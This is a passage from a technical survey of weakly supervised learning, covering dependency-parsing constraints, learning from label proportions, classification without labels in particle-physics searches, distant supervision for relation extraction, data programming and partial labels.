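| Slovene | 38.5 | 48.4 | 50.9 |
| Spanish | 28.0 | 58.4 | 67.2 |
| Swedish | 45.3 | 58.3 | 62.1 |

Without the rules, the same parser got only 24.9% of English attachments right, so its more detailed model was no help by itself. The rule that prepositions head nouns mattered most. Removing it lowered accuracy by 10.9 points in English and 13.8 in Spanish, although it describes only 5.1% and 8.2% of the correct dependencies. Errors on one attachment can force errors on others, which may be why the loss was larger than that share.

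Besides facts about language, the rules supply some of the annotators' conventions, which the text alone doesn't settle. Naseem and colleagues make verbs depend on auxiliaries, though they point out that the sentences are equally consistent with the reverse. Another such rule makes articles depend on nouns, and dropping it lowered the English score by 7.2 points.

The parser also learned from the text. Michael Collins wrote a different set of rules for English, complete enough to parse a sentence without training. These rules scored 70.0% alone, and training the model with them as an expectation constraint raised the score to 73.8%. On sentences of up to twenty words, the trained model scored 66.1% with the English rules but only 50.4% with the universal ones, so the universal rules were much less adequate for longer sentences.

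Naseem and colleagues also tested their parser with twenty rules from an earlier parser that used generalized expectation. Their parser scored 64.9% and the earlier one scored 61.3%, even though the earlier one had a separate target for each rule. The two parsers used different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method.

The annotated trees themselves fall short of the 80% requirement. Only 70% of the English dependencies match the rules, and the average for the six languages is 63%. Yet setting each language's threshold to its true percentage gave worse results than using 80%. Gillenwater and colleagues similarly found that most of the grammars trained with their penalty used fewer kinds of dependency than the annotated trees, but were still more accurate than grammars that used too many. A constraint can evidently improve a model by pushing it away from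 a common error, even if the correct answer violates the constraint.

### Choosing constraints and applying them to new text

This makes it hard to choose a constraint's strength without labels, because the true value, even if known, may not be the best one. Gillenwater and colleagues found no reliable measure on unannotated text for choosing the strength, so they used the annotated English test sentences. Naseem and colleagues tuned their 80% threshold on English, though anything from 75% to 90% gave results within 2.5 points. Graça and colleagues used a small set of hand-aligned sentences to decide when to stop training.

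The 90% requirement for transferred dependencies is an exception. Ganchev and colleagues divided the translated text into two parts, trained parsers with different requirements on one part, and chose the requirement whose parser kept the most transferred dependencies in the other. This method needed no parse trees in the new language, but it measured agreement with the transferred dependencies, including any that were wrong.

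A small change in strength can also lead training to a different local maximum. For one of Gillenwater and colleagues' models, strengths of 120, 140 and 160 gave accuracies of 55.0%, 62.4% and 54.7%. More specific constraints made training less sensitive to its starting point. The transferred dependencies were informative enough for the parser to learn even when all its parameters started equal. With Collins's English rules, the accuracy of Naseem and colleagues' parser had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over five random starts, compared with 8.0 for Klein and Manning's model.

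Searching for λ also takes time. Graça and colleagues found that solving the symmetry constraint precisely rather than roughly increased training time from 14 minutes to over four hours on 10,000 sentence pairs. The precise solution was worth the extra time because it raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 70% to 85%.

Finally, the constraint applies to q on the training text, and the learned model may not satisfy it on new text. One remedy is to find the closest q again for each new sentence and use that for the prediction. This improved word alignment, where the one-to-one and symmetry constraints make sense for any pair of sentences. It lowered accuracy for Gillenwater and colleagues' parsers, whose penalty depends on the whole corpus. The parsers trained on transferred dependencies cannot use this remedy because a new Bulgarian or Spanish sentence comes without an English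 translation, so the constraint affects their predictions only through the parameters fitted in training.

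## Training classifiers from group proportions

In document classification, each target applied to the documents containing one labeled word. Sometimes people know less, only the percentage of each class in a whole group of examples. *Learning from label proportions* uses these percentages to train a classifier for single examples. The result depends heavily on whether there is one group or several groups with different percentages.

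### One group

Mann and McCallum (2010), in *Generalized Expectation Criteria for Semi-Supervised Learning with Weakly Labeled Data*, used a single group and a few labeled examples. Their method, *label regularization*, is a generalized expectation criterion whose target is the class distribution of the unlabeled data. Training maximizes

log-likelihood of the labeled examples − λD(p̂ ‖ p̃)

together with the usual Gaussian prior. Here p̂ is the known class distribution, p̃ is the average of the model's predictions over the unlabeled examples, and λ is ten times the number of labeled examples.

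Suppose three classes make up 50%, 35% and 15% of the data. A model that assigns those probabilities to every example matches the target proportions exactly. Mann and McCallum found that training occasionally reached this trivial solution, and the classifier then gave every test example the same label.

Mann and McCallum would have preferred to count each example's most probable class and compare the counts with the target. The trivial solution would then score badly, because every example would count toward the first class. But such counts change in jumps, so they provide no gradient for training. Instead, they divided the model's scores by a *temperature* T before converting them to probabilities, which makes the predictions more extreme when T is below 1. With T = 0.1, a prediction of 50/35/15 becomes roughly 97/3/0, which is far from the target.

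This discourages the trivial solution but doesn't eliminate it, because a model that predicts about 35/34/31 for every example before the adjustment still matches the target afterward. Mann and McCallum used T = 0.1 for tasks with more than two classes. For two-class tasks they used T = 1, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

One of the two-class tasks was to predict the local shape of a protein at each amino acid. With two labeled examples and the class proportions, label regularization got 57.08% right. A support vector machine, another standard classifier, got 55.41% right with 100 labeled examples and no proportions. Always choosing the larger class would do slightly better than either method, at 57.19%, based on the class sizes of 47,856 and 35,823 amino acids listed in the benchmark chapter of *Semi-Supervised Learning*, a 2006 book edited by Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien. The comparison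 therefore doesn't show that one percentage can replace 98 labels.

A model stuck in the trivial solution would make this same constant prediction. The standard error between runs was also only 0.03 points, compared with 0.5 for the same model trained without the proportions, as one would expect if nearly all the predictions were the same. With 100 labels, label regularization reached 58.51%, only 1.3 points better than the constant prediction. With 1,000 labels, it scored 65.44%, and ordinary training scored 65.43%.

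The proportions helped more on the apartment advertisements and citations from the earlier experiments, which have about a dozen fields. Mann and McCallum compared true proportions, counted from all the labeled data, with estimates from only the labeled examples used in training. The table gives the percentage of words labeled correctly.

| Labeled examples | Labels only | With estimated proportions | With true proportions |
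|---|---|---|---|
| 5 advertisements | 48.4 | 51.9 | 56.2 |
| 10 advertisements | 55.9 | 57.5 | 63.0 |
| 100 advertisements | 75.8 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| 5 citations | 52.4 | 52.4 | 54.7 |
| 10 citations | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |
| 100 citations | 72.7 | 72.4 | 72.0 |

On citations, estimated proportions gave no benefit, so the gains with few labels came from outside knowledge of the proportions. That knowledge can be fairly rough. In a task of finding names in text, 84% of the words belonged to the largest class, and accuracy fell only slightly when Mann and McCallum gave the model a figure of 61% instead. Their test flattened the proportions without changing which class was largest, so it doesn't show what happens when the classes are ranked in the wrong order.

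### Two groups with different proportions

A second group with a different proportion of positives rules out giving every example the same prediction, because that prediction cannot average 30% positive in one group and 70% in the other. Comparing the groups can also show what each class looks like.

Suppose each example has one measured feature. In the first group, 30% of the examples are positive and the feature averages 1.6. If μ₁ is the mean of the positive class and μ₀ the mean of the negative class, then

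0.3μ₁ + 0.7μ₀ = 1.6

This equation has infinitely many solutions. The means could be 3 and 1, they could both be 1.6, or they could be −4 and 4, which reverses the classes. Now suppose that 70% of the second group is positive and its average is 2.4:

0.7μ₁ + 0.3μ₀ = 2.4

Adding the equations gives μ₁ + μ₀ = 4, and subtracting the first from the second gives 0.4(μ₁ − μ₀) = 0.8. The positive mean is therefore 3 and the negative mean is 1.

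For logistic regression, this is as good as having the labels. With weight w and constant c, its log-likelihood is

Σᵢ yᵢ(wxᵢ + c) − Σᵢ log(1 + exp(wxᵢ + c))

where yᵢ is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones. The labels affect only two totals, the number of positive examples and the sum of their features. The proportions give the first total, and multiplying it by μ₁ gives the second. With more features, the same two equations give the class means of each one. Mann and McCallum contrast their own method with earlier work by Quadrianto and colleagues, which relied on several groups with very different class proportions.

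The groups' proportions must differ enough to outweigh chance variation. If the proportions of positives in two groups differ by 0.4, an error of 0.1 in the difference between the group averages becomes an error of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 in the gap between the class means. If the groups were 49% and 51% positive, the same error would become 0.1/0.02 = 5.

Some mistakes in the stated proportions do little harm. If someone reports 20% and 80% instead of 30% and 70%, the equations give means of 2.67 and 1.33. The midpoint is still 2, so a classifier that puts its threshold there makes the same decisions. But reporting 30% and 50% moves the midpoint to 2.4, and reporting 70% and 30% reverses the classes.

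The equations also assume that each class has the same mean in both groups. Suppose the feature is unrelated to the class but is higher in the second group for some other reason, so that both classes average 1.6 in the first group and 2.4 in the second. The equations still give class means of 3 and 1, and the classifier learns to distinguish the groups instead of the classes. We can't detect this error from the two averages, but a third group might reveal it. If half of that group is positive and the assumption holds, its average should be 2.0.

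### Classification without labels

Particle physicists often have such groups. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce quarks and gluons, which turn into narrow sprays of particles called *jets*. Physicists would like to know which jets came from quarks, but real collisions have no labels, and simulations don't reliably reproduce the details of jets. But physicists can select one set of collisions rich in quark jets and another rich in gluon jets.

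Metodiev, Nachman and Thaler (2017) showed in *Classification without labels* that training a classifier doesn't require knowing the class proportions. They trained an ordinary classifier to tell which set a jet came from, then used it unchanged to separate quarks from gluons.

To see why this works, call the two classes signal and background, with distributions p_S(x) and p_B(x). If the two sets contain fractions f₁ and f₂ of signal, their distributions are

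p₁(x) = f₁p_S(x) + (1 − f₁)p_B(x)

p₂(x) = f₂p_S(x) + (1 − f₂)p_B(x)

The best way to separate signal from background is to rank examples by the likelihood ratio L = p_S(x)/p_B(x) and accept those above some threshold. By a standard result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other classifier accepts more signal for the same amount of background. Likewise, the best classifier for the two sets ranks examples by p₁(x)/p₂(x). Dividing both mixtures by p_B(x) gives

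p₁/p₂ = (f₁L + 1 − f₁) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)

and the derivative with respect to L is

(f₁ − f₂) / (f₂L + 1 − f₂)²

This is positive whenever f₁ exceeds f₂, so the two ratios put all examples in the same order, and the best classifier for the sets is also the best classifier for the classes. If f₁ is smaller than f₂, the order reverses. Metodiev and colleagues acknowledge that an equivalent theorem had already appeared in research on noisy labels. Labeling every jet in the first set "quark" and every jet in the second "gluon" produces labels that are often wrong, at a different rate for each class.

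Mixing signal and background preserves the ranking of examples but shrinks the differences between them. If one set is 80% signal and the other is 20%, an example that is 4 times as probable under signal as under background is only 2.1 times as probable in the first set as in the second. If the sets are 51% and 49% signal, the ratio falls to 1.02, and a classifier needs a great deal of data to detect the difference.

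The order also doesn't determine where to put the threshold, so Metodiev and colleagues set it using two smaller sets with known proportions. Suppose these are 80% and 20% signal, and a threshold accepts 68% of the first set and 32% of the second. The accepted fractions of signal, s, and background, b, then satisfy 0.8s + 0.2b = 0.68 and 0.2s + 0.8b = 0.32, so the threshold accepts 80% of the signal and 20% of the background.

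They tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true labels. In the first test, a single variable followed a normal distribution within each class. Classification without labels did about as well as a method that was given the proportions, and both approached the performance of full supervision when the training set was large and the proportions were far apart. Wrong proportions barely affected the other method's performance unless they were close to 50%. These wrong proportions were symmetric, like the 20% and 80% in the class-mean example, which left the midpoint unchanged.

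The second test used five measurements of each simulated jet, such as its width and the number of particles in it. A small neural network trained on 150,000 jets from sets that were 80% and 20% quark did about as well as the same network trained on labeled jets.

The main assumption was certain to hold in this test because Metodiev and colleagues made both sets by mixing the same simulated quark and gluon jets. Real quark jets differ slightly from one kind of collision to another because the other particles in the collision affect them. The researchers suggest using more than two sets to look for such differences.

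### Searching for unknown particles

Physicists can also use the method to search for a class that no one has described. Suppose an unknown heavy particle A decays into two lighter particles, each of which produces one jet. The combined mass of the two jets will be close to the mass of A. If A exists, collisions in a window around that mass contain some signal, while collisions with higher or lower masses, in the *sidebands*, contain almost none. Ordinary collisions should look much the same in both. A classifier trained to separate the window from the sidebands should therefore learn to recognize A, even though physicists have no examples of it.

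*Dijet resonance search with weak supervision* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2020) was the first to do this with real data, using collisions that the ATLAS detector recorded from 2015 to 2018. The classifier's only inputs were the mass of each of the two jets. The physicists kept the 10% or the 1% of collisions that the classifier rated most like those in the window, then checked whether the combined masses formed a bump. They never applied a network to collisions it had trained on, because it could have memorized chance features of the window and created a false bump.

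When simulated particles were added to the real data as a test, the networks selected jet masses close to those of the added particles. Without added particles, the networks selected scattered regions that differed from one window to the next.

The search found no new particle. The largest excess, 3.0 standard deviations, was not significant given how many places the physicists had looked. For some combinations of masses, the search was up to ten times as sensitive as one that ignored the individual jets, but for others the network failed to find the added signal and the search was less sensitive than earlier ones. If the sidebands contain no signal, f₂ is zero and the ratio between the sets is f₁L + 1 − f₁. If one collision in a thousand in the window is signal, even a collision 100 times as probable under signal as under background has a ratio of only 1.1.

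Background that differs between the window and the sidebands causes a more serious problem. Heavier pairs of jets tend to contain heavier single jets, so a classifier can partly predict the combined mass from the individual masses. It could then select collisions from the window because of their combined mass and produce a bump even if there is no new particle. The ATLAS physicists reduced this risk by replacing each jet's mass with its rank among jets in the same mass range, but this limited the features they could use.

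The ATLAS Collaboration (2025), in *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics*, removed the sidebands from the comparison. It used them instead to estimate what ordinary collisions inside the window should look like, and trained the classifier to separate this estimate from the real data. One version of the estimate started from simulated collisions. A network A learned to tell real from simulated collisions in the sidebands, and each simulated collision in the window then received the weight

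A(x) / (1 − A(x))

which is large for kinds of collision that the simulation produces too rarely. The other version used no simulation and learned how to transform sideband collisions into ones with masses in the window.

These estimates let the physicists add features describing the internal structure of the jets, but the estimates weren't accurate enough in every mass window. The lowest of the eight windows failed the validation tests, so the physicists dropped it. They attribute the failure to a different relationship between the individual and combined masses in that window. In the other seven, the largest excess was 1.26 standard deviations.

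Ten classifiers were trained for each window from different random starting points. When there is a signal, most of them select the same kind of collision. Otherwise they tend to select different kinds, because nothing in the data favors one over another. Agreement can't prove that the classifiers have found a new particle, since a flaw in the background estimate could have the same effect.

In *Model-agnostic search for dijet resonances with anomalous jet substructure in proton-proton collisions*, the CMS Collaboration (2024) compared five methods on data from a second detector. Three were based on classification without labels, and one of these was designed to increase the fraction of signal in the window set. If both B and C are unusual particles, an odd-looking jet on one side of a collision suggests that the other jet is also signal. To train the classifier for one jet, the physicists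 therefore used collisions in which the other jet was among the 20% that a separate program ranked as most unusual.

None of the five general methods found a significant excess. In tests with simulated particles, the largest improvement was for a particle that ultimately decays into four top quarks. The physicists could have discovered it at a production rate 6.4 times lower than a search that ignored jet structure would have needed. But for particles with a mass of 3 TeV (about 3,200 times the mass of a proton), even the best method set limits two to three times weaker than that simple search did when only one of the two jets was distinctive. A search designed for a specific particle was also more sensitive to it than any of the five methods.

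### Counts from many small groups

Group counts can also keep individual labels private. For example, an advertiser may want to predict which ad views lead to purchases, but a privacy system releases only the number of purchases in each group of ten views. The system groups views at random, so every group has the same expected proportion of purchases, and a classifier has to learn from the chance differences between groups.

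Suppose 30% of all views lead to a purchase, and one group of ten has four purchases. For any one view in the group, the other nine should account for 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 purchases on average, which leaves 1.3. This is an impossible value for a label, but across many random groups the estimates for views with the same features average out to their true purchase rate. In general, if α is the observed proportion in a group of size k and p is the overall rate, the estimate for each view is

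kα − (k − 1)p

All ten views in the group get the same estimate, so averaging over the group does not reduce the noise. The variance of the estimate is kp(1 − p), which is 2.1 for groups of ten and 21 for groups of 100, compared with 0.21 for a single true label. *Easy Learning from Label Proportions* (2023) proves a similar result for the gradients used in training. Its bound on the squared size of the gradient contains a term proportional to (k − 2)p(1 − p), even after the gradient is averaged over a group.

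Recent theory measures how much data this noise costs. *Optimal Learning from Label Proportions with General Loss Functions* (2025) bounds the error in estimating how much better one classifier is than another. Part of the bound has the form

σ√(log(|H|/δ) / m)

where |H| is the number of candidate classifiers, δ is the probability that the bound fails, and σ measures how much the estimates vary. The number m counts groups, so a million views in groups of 100 contribute only 10,000. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity for Learning with Label Proportions* (2025) likewise has some error terms that shrink with the number of groups and others that shrink with the number of examples.

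Small groups are better for training but give people less privacy. With a purchase rate of 30%, about 3% of groups of ten contain no purchases, and a count of zero reveals all ten answers. Someone who already knows nine of the answers can always work out the tenth from the count. Adding random noise to the counts can prevent this but reduces accuracy further.

Learning from proportions may be computationally too hard even with plenty of data. *On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions* (2020) studies the case of a single group, where the learned rule only has to predict the right proportion of positive examples. For the usual classes of rules with limited flexibility, any class that can be learned efficiently from proportions can also be learned efficiently from labels, but the converse is false.

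One counterexample is a rule that makes a string of bits positive if at least one of certain chosen bits is 1. The chosen bits are easy to find with labels, because any bit that is 1 in a negative example can't be one of them. This elimination doesn't work with a proportion, which doesn't show which examples are negative. The paper proves that such rules are hard to learn from proportions, as are rules that depend on whether the number of 1s among the chosen bits is odd. Rules that compare a weighted sum of the bits with a threshold, as logistic regression does, can still be learned if all strings are equally common.

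## Extracting relations by matching text to a knowledge base

A database of facts can also describe a group of examples without labeling any of them. *Relation extraction* is the task of finding facts in text, such as who founded a company or where someone was born. *Distant supervision* replaces labeled sentences with the millions of such facts already in databases. It collects sentences that name two entities the database lists as related, then trains a model on them as examples of that relation.

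Suppose a database lists Leeds as the birthplace of Ada Moreno, and three sentences name both:

- "Ada Moreno was born in Leeds in 1951."
- "Ada Moreno will speak in Leeds on Friday."
- "Ada Moreno is the mayor of Leeds."

The sentence about 1951 states the birthplace, the one about Friday only mentions the person and the city, and the one about the mayor states a different relation. Labeling each sentence by whether it states the birthplace gives 2³ = 8 possible labelings, and the database entry doesn't determine which is correct.

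### Every sentence expresses the relation

The simplest assumption is that every sentence naming both entities expresses their relation. Only one labeling of the Moreno sentences fits this assumption, and two of its labels are wrong.

In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) applied this idea to Freebase, a public database built partly from Wikipedia's fact tables. They used 1.8 million facts about 940,000 entities, covering 102 relations, and trained on 800,000 Wikipedia articles. For each pair of entities, they pooled features from all the sentences naming both. These features included the words between the two names and the grammatical path connecting them. Logistic regression predicted the relation from the pooled features. They used a random 1% of the pairs that Freebase did not connect as examples of unrelated pairs.

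Mintz and colleagues claimed only that such a sentence "might express" the relation, but pooling still counts the sentence about Friday's talk as evidence of a birthplace. The method relies on misleading wording being less consistent across entity pairs than wording that states the relation.

The system then looked for new facts in 400,000 other articles, and human judges checked samples for the ten most common relations. On average, 69% of the top 100 predictions for each relation were correct, and 67% of the top 1,000. Precision in the top 1,000 was 91% for birthplaces but 46% for film directors, where a phrase like "Steven Spielberg's film" could equally describe a writer or a producer.

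### At least one sentence expresses the relation

Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often the assumption fails. They checked 100 matched sentences for each of three relations in two collections of text. The table gives the percentage that did not express the relation.

| Relation | New York Times | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
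| Nationality | 38 | 20 |
| Birthplace | 35 | 20 |
| One place contains another | 20 | 10 |

The average is 31% for the newspaper and 17% for Wikipedia, although the paper's text gives 13% for Wikipedia. News reports often name a person and their country because something happened there, without stating the person's nationality.

Riedel and colleagues therefore required only that *at least one* sentence express the relation. For Moreno, this rules out just one of the eight labelings, the one in which no sentence states the birthplace. The correct labeling now satisfies the constraint, as do six wrong ones.

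The learner has to use other pairs of entities to narrow down which sentences express a relation. It must treat sentences about pairs that Freebase does not connect as expressing no relation. Phrases like "will speak in" occur with many of these pairs, so they are weaker evidence of a birthplace than "was born in", which occurs mostly with listed birthplaces.

The model has one variable for the relation between two entities and a yes-or-no variable for each sentence. During training, the program compares successive guesses at their values. For a related pair, a guess gets 1 point if at least one sentence is a "yes" and loses 1 point otherwise. For an unrelated pair, it loses a point for every "yes". Another point depends on whether the guessed relation matches Freebase. If the model ranks the guess with fewer points higher, the program adjusts the weights. Riedel and colleagues present this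 as a form of constraint-driven learning, the approach that Chang and colleagues used for citations.

On New York Times text, 91% of the top 1,000 predictions were correct under the weaker constraint, compared with 87% under the original assumption. For company founders, precision in the top 100 rose from 45% to 72%. The original method had learned to treat "director of" as a sign of a founder, because many founders are also directors. When Riedel and colleagues tested against Freebase facts withheld from training, the weaker constraint also gave higher precision at each level of *recall*, the share of true facts that a system finds.

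They also trained a model that had the sentence variables but still required every sentence to express the relation. Human judges found its predictions less accurate than the simpler original method's, so the improvement came from the weaker constraint, not the more detailed model.

### Several relations between the same entities

Riedel and colleagues' model allows only one relation per pair of entities, so it can't learn that Moreno is both a native of Leeds and its mayor. *Knowledge-Based Weak Supervision for Information Extraction of Overlapping Relations* (Hoffmann, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) found that 18.3% of the Freebase facts matching New York Times sentences from 2007 involved overlapping relations.

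MultiR assigns each sentence one relation or none. A relation holds for the pair exactly when at least one sentence expresses it. Suppose the database lists Moreno as both a native and the mayor. Each of the three sentences can be about birth, office or neither, which gives 27 possible labelings, and 12 of them use both relations.

For each entity pair, MultiR first gives every sentence its highest-scoring relation. If the resulting set of relations differs from the set the database lists for that pair, MultiR searches for the best labeling that produces exactly the listed relations, then adjusts its weights to favor that labeling.

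In a sample of hand-checked sentences, MultiR reached 72.4% precision and 51.9% recall, for an F1 of 60.5%. When Hoffmann and colleagues instead made each fact a separate training example, precision rose by 12 points on average but recall fell by 26, and F1 dropped to 40.3%. Allowing overlaps therefore mainly improved recall. The recall figures are probably too high, because the sample included only sentences that matched Freebase or from which some system had extracted a relation.

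The matches were often less accurate than Riedel and colleagues' sample suggests. Only 12% of the birthplace matches stated a birthplace, compared with 65% in the earlier sample. MultiR still learned to recognize birthplaces, with an estimated precision of 100% and recall of 33%. But it learned nothing useful about the administrative divisions of countries, where only 0.2% of the matches were correct. Nearly all of those matches stated only that one place contains another, so even the at-least-one constraint was usually false.

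*Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction* (Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2012) replaced the fixed at-least-one rule with a learned one. One classifier labels each sentence. Then a separate classifier for each relation uses the labels of all the sentences to decide whether that relation holds for the pair. The relation classifiers can learn which relations tend to occur together and which exclude each other. For example, the version with only an at-least-one feature predicted both that Mexico City is a division of Mexico and that it contains Mexico, an error the full version avoided.

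Training is a form of hard EM, starting from sentence labels that follow the original assumption. The table gives results, scored against Freebase, for pairs that appear in at least ten sentences. Mintz and colleagues' method appears in an improved version that treats each sentence as a separate example and can predict several relations per pair.

| Method | Constraint on the sentences for a listed relation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
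|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mintz and colleagues, improved | All express it | 43.8 | 36.8 | 40.0 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, reimplemented | At least one expresses it | 48.6 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Surdeanu and colleagues, restricted | At least one, as a learned feature | 56.1 | 32.5 | 41.1 |
| Surdeanu and colleagues, full | The same, with dependencies between relations | 64.8 | 31.6 | 42.6 |

The later methods gained precision but lost some recall. This test included only 90 pairs with a known relation. On all the pairs in Riedel and colleagues' dataset, the full method's best F1 was only just over one point higher than the improved original's. A likely reason is that 53.6% of the related pairs in the training data appear in just one sentence, so "every sentence" and "at least one sentence" are the same constraint for those pairs.

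### Facts missing from the database

All these methods treat two entities as unrelated if the database doesn't connect them. But *Distant Supervision for Relation Extraction with an Incomplete Knowledge Base* (Min, Grishman and colleagues, 2013) found that Freebase had no birthplace for 93.8% of the people in it and no nationality for 78.5%. If Moreno's birthplace were missing, the sentence that states it would become a negative example.

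Min and colleagues hand-checked 200 pairs labeled as unrelated in Riedel and colleagues' dataset and found that the text did express a relation for 8.5% of them. The dataset has 134 such pairs for every pair listed in the knowledge base, so at that rate missed relations outnumber listed ones by about 11 to 1. Researchers usually trained on only a tenth of the unlisted pairs, which still leaves slightly more missed relations than listed ones.

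To correct this, Min and colleagues left the unlisted pairs unlabeled and instead fixed the overall share of positives, much like the class proportions in the previous section. On a second dataset with human-checked answers, their method had higher precision than three earlier methods at almost every level of recall.

Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, in *Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction*, turned MultiR's two hard constraints into soft ones. Their program chooses the sentence labels that maximize

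(total score of the sentence labels) + α × (listed facts expressed) − β × (unlisted facts expressed)

A fact counts as expressed if at least one sentence expresses it. With very large α and β, the model becomes MultiR. Suppose the penalty β is 5 and each sentence stating an unlisted birthplace adds 2 to the score. One such sentence does not outweigh the penalty, but three do, since 6 − 5 = 1.

A true fact about Barack Obama is also less likely to be missing from Freebase than one about a little-known rugby player, so Ritter and colleagues made β larger for entities that appear often in Freebase. They also set α separately for groups of relations, after briefly checking how often the matches were correct. On hand-checked sentences, soft constraints increased the area under the precision-recall curve by 17%, or 27% with these adjustments.

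Yet when Ritter and colleagues scored the same approach against Freebase, its precision was generally lower than MultiR's, but its recall was about twice as high. Automatic scoring against a database counts a correct prediction as an error if the database lacks the fact. Hoffmann and colleagues had already checked MultiR's ten most confident "errors" and found all ten were true facts missing from Freebase.

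### Re-annotating the tests

*Manual Evaluation Matters* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2021) measured how unreliable these automatic tests were. Four people labeled each of 9,744 sentences from a cleaned version of NYT10, Riedel and colleagues' dataset. The automatic labels were wrong for 53% of the entity pairs. Of the facts in the automatic labels, 69.1% were correct, but the labels included only 33.9% of the facts that the annotators found.

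The new labels changed the ranking of the models. The table below shows F1 scores for BERT, a language model pretrained on large amounts of text, and for smaller neural networks.

| Model | Automatic labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.6 | 62.9 |
| RESIDE | 40.5 | 43.3 |
| RL-DSRE | 39.5 | 55.9 |
| PCNN with attention | 39.1 | 56.5 |
| BGWA | 37.4 | 54.0 |

The increases mean little, because 96% of the sentences in the original test had no relation, compared with 32% in the hand-labeled one. But RESIDE fell from second place to last. Gao and colleagues suspect that it relied too much on entity types, such as person or city, and not enough on the sentence.

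BERT had a related problem. It predicted that Arthur Schnitzler was born in Vienna from a sentence saying only that he wrote a story set there. He was born in Vienna, so an automatic test would count the prediction as correct even though the sentence doesn't support it, and training had rewarded the same mistake. Hiding the entities' names made BERT's most confident predictions more precise, but it found fewer facts overall.

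The at-least-one constraint also stopped helping with BERT. On the human labels, it raised the F1 of PCNN, a smaller network, from 52.6 to 54.8 but lowered BERT's from 62.9 to 61.9. Gao and colleagues suggest that BERT's pretraining already lets it pick out relations from noisy examples.

*Towards Accurate and Consistent Evaluation* (2020) reports that earlier hand-labeled tests of distant supervision were very small, and that only 30 of the 58 relations in the original NYT10 appeared in both the training and test data.

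Human-annotated datasets had errors too. For DocRED, a collection of documents, people revised relations that a program had recommended, but many true relations were still missing. *Revisiting DocRED* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2022) added the missing relations to 4,053 documents. Models trained and tested on the revised data scored about 13 F1 points higher, partly because the training data was better and partly because the scoring was fairer.

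Crowdworkers labeled individual sentences for the TACRED dataset. Stoica, Platanios and Poczos (2021) relabeled the dataset in *Re-TACRED* and found that 23.9% of the original labels were incorrect. *TACRED Revisited* (2020) rechecked about 5,000 of the hardest examples and attributed 8 points of F1 error on the test set to incorrect labels.

### Estimating the accuracy of rules from their agreement

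A database match is one of many unreliable rules for labeling a sentence. Another rule might label a sentence "yes" if it contains "born", and a third might label it "no" if the verb is in the future tense. *Data programming* combines such rules by treating the true label as a latent variable and estimating each rule's accuracy from how often the rules agree. The rules' labels, weighted by these estimates, are then used to train a classifier.

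To see how agreement can reveal accuracy, write each vote and the true label as +1 or −1. Let aᵢ be twice the accuracy of rule i, minus 1, so a perfect rule has aᵢ = 1 and a coin flip has aᵢ = 0. Let mᵢⱼ be the rate at which rules i and j agree, minus the rate at which they disagree. If each rule is equally accurate on both classes, and the rules make their errors independently, then mᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ. With three rules, this gives

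a₁² = m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃

Suppose rules 1 and 2 agree on 74% of sentences, rules 1 and 3 on 66%, and rules 2 and 3 on 62%. Then m₁₂ = 0.48, m₁₃ = 0.32 and m₂₃ = 0.24, so a₁² = 0.64. Rule 1 is therefore right either 90% or 10% of the time, and the same calculation gives 80% or 20% for rule 2 and 70% or 30% for rule 3. Reversing every true label leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so the designer must also assume that the rules are mostly right.

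The estimated accuracies determine how much each vote counts. Suppose both classes are equally common, rule 1 votes "yes" and the other two vote "no". The odds of "yes" are then 9 × 1/4 × 3/7 ≈ 0.96, so the two answers are almost equally likely, although a simple majority vote would give "no".

These estimates can fail badly if the rules are not independent. Suppose rule 1 is still 90% accurate, but rules 2 and 3 are copies of one rule that is 70% accurate. The copies always agree, so m₂₃ = 1, while m₁₂ and m₁₃ are both 0.32. The formula now gives an accuracy of 100% for the copied rule and 66% for rule 1.

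Real rules often use the same inputs, though they are seldom exact copies. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis*, by Varma, He and colleagues, gives the example of rules for judging whether a bone tumor is aggressive. One rule uses the tumor's perimeter in an X-ray, and another uses its brightness divided by its perimeter, so a bad measurement of the perimeter can make both rules wrong. Their system, Coral, analyzes the rules' source code to find shared inputs and includes the resulting dependencies in the model. This step needs no data, but it misses dependencies between different measurements that tend to vary together, such as area and perimeter.

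Coral scored up to 3.81 F1 points higher than a method that learned the dependencies from the votes. In a radiology task, Varma and colleagues used Coral to label additional training images, which raised accuracy by 3.07 points over training on the hand-labeled images alone. In another task, a classifier trained using six rules about the positions and sizes of objects in images came within 0.74 F1 points of a fully supervised one.

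Language models can now replace many hand-written rules, as in the text classifiers from 2025 and 2026 described earlier. But comparing one model's answers to two different prompts would probably reveal less about its accuracy than comparing its answers with an unrelated rule, because both answers depend on the same training. If the model has wrongly learned that Moreno was born in London, both prompts may produce that answer, and their agreement would make both prompts look more accurate than they are.

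## Naming faces from captions, and when ambiguous labels are enough

In relation extraction, a database supplied one relation for a group of sentences, any of which might state it. A news photo's caption instead lists the people in the photo but usually doesn't match the names to faces, so each face has several *candidate names*, one of which is correct. Researchers call such a set a *partial* or *ambiguous label*. In *Learning from Partial Labels*, Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011) trained classifiers on these sets and worked out when they contain enough information to learn the correct names.

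### The cast of *Lost*

Cour and colleagues built their largest dataset from 100 hours of the television series *Lost* and *C.S.I.* A screenplay shows which characters speak in a scene, so those characters became the candidate names for every face in the scene. A face detector found about 100,000 faces per episode, and discarding poor detections and near-duplicates left about 1,000. They also dropped scenes with four or more characters, so each face had one to three candidates, with an average of 2.13 in *Lost*. About 1% of the candidate sets lacked the right name, in some cases because a character spoke Korean and the closed captions left out his lines.

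The classifier gives each name a a score gₐ(x) for face x and chooses the highest. For each face, training minimizes

ψ(average of gₐ(x) over the candidates) + Σ ψ(−gₐ(x)), summed over all other names

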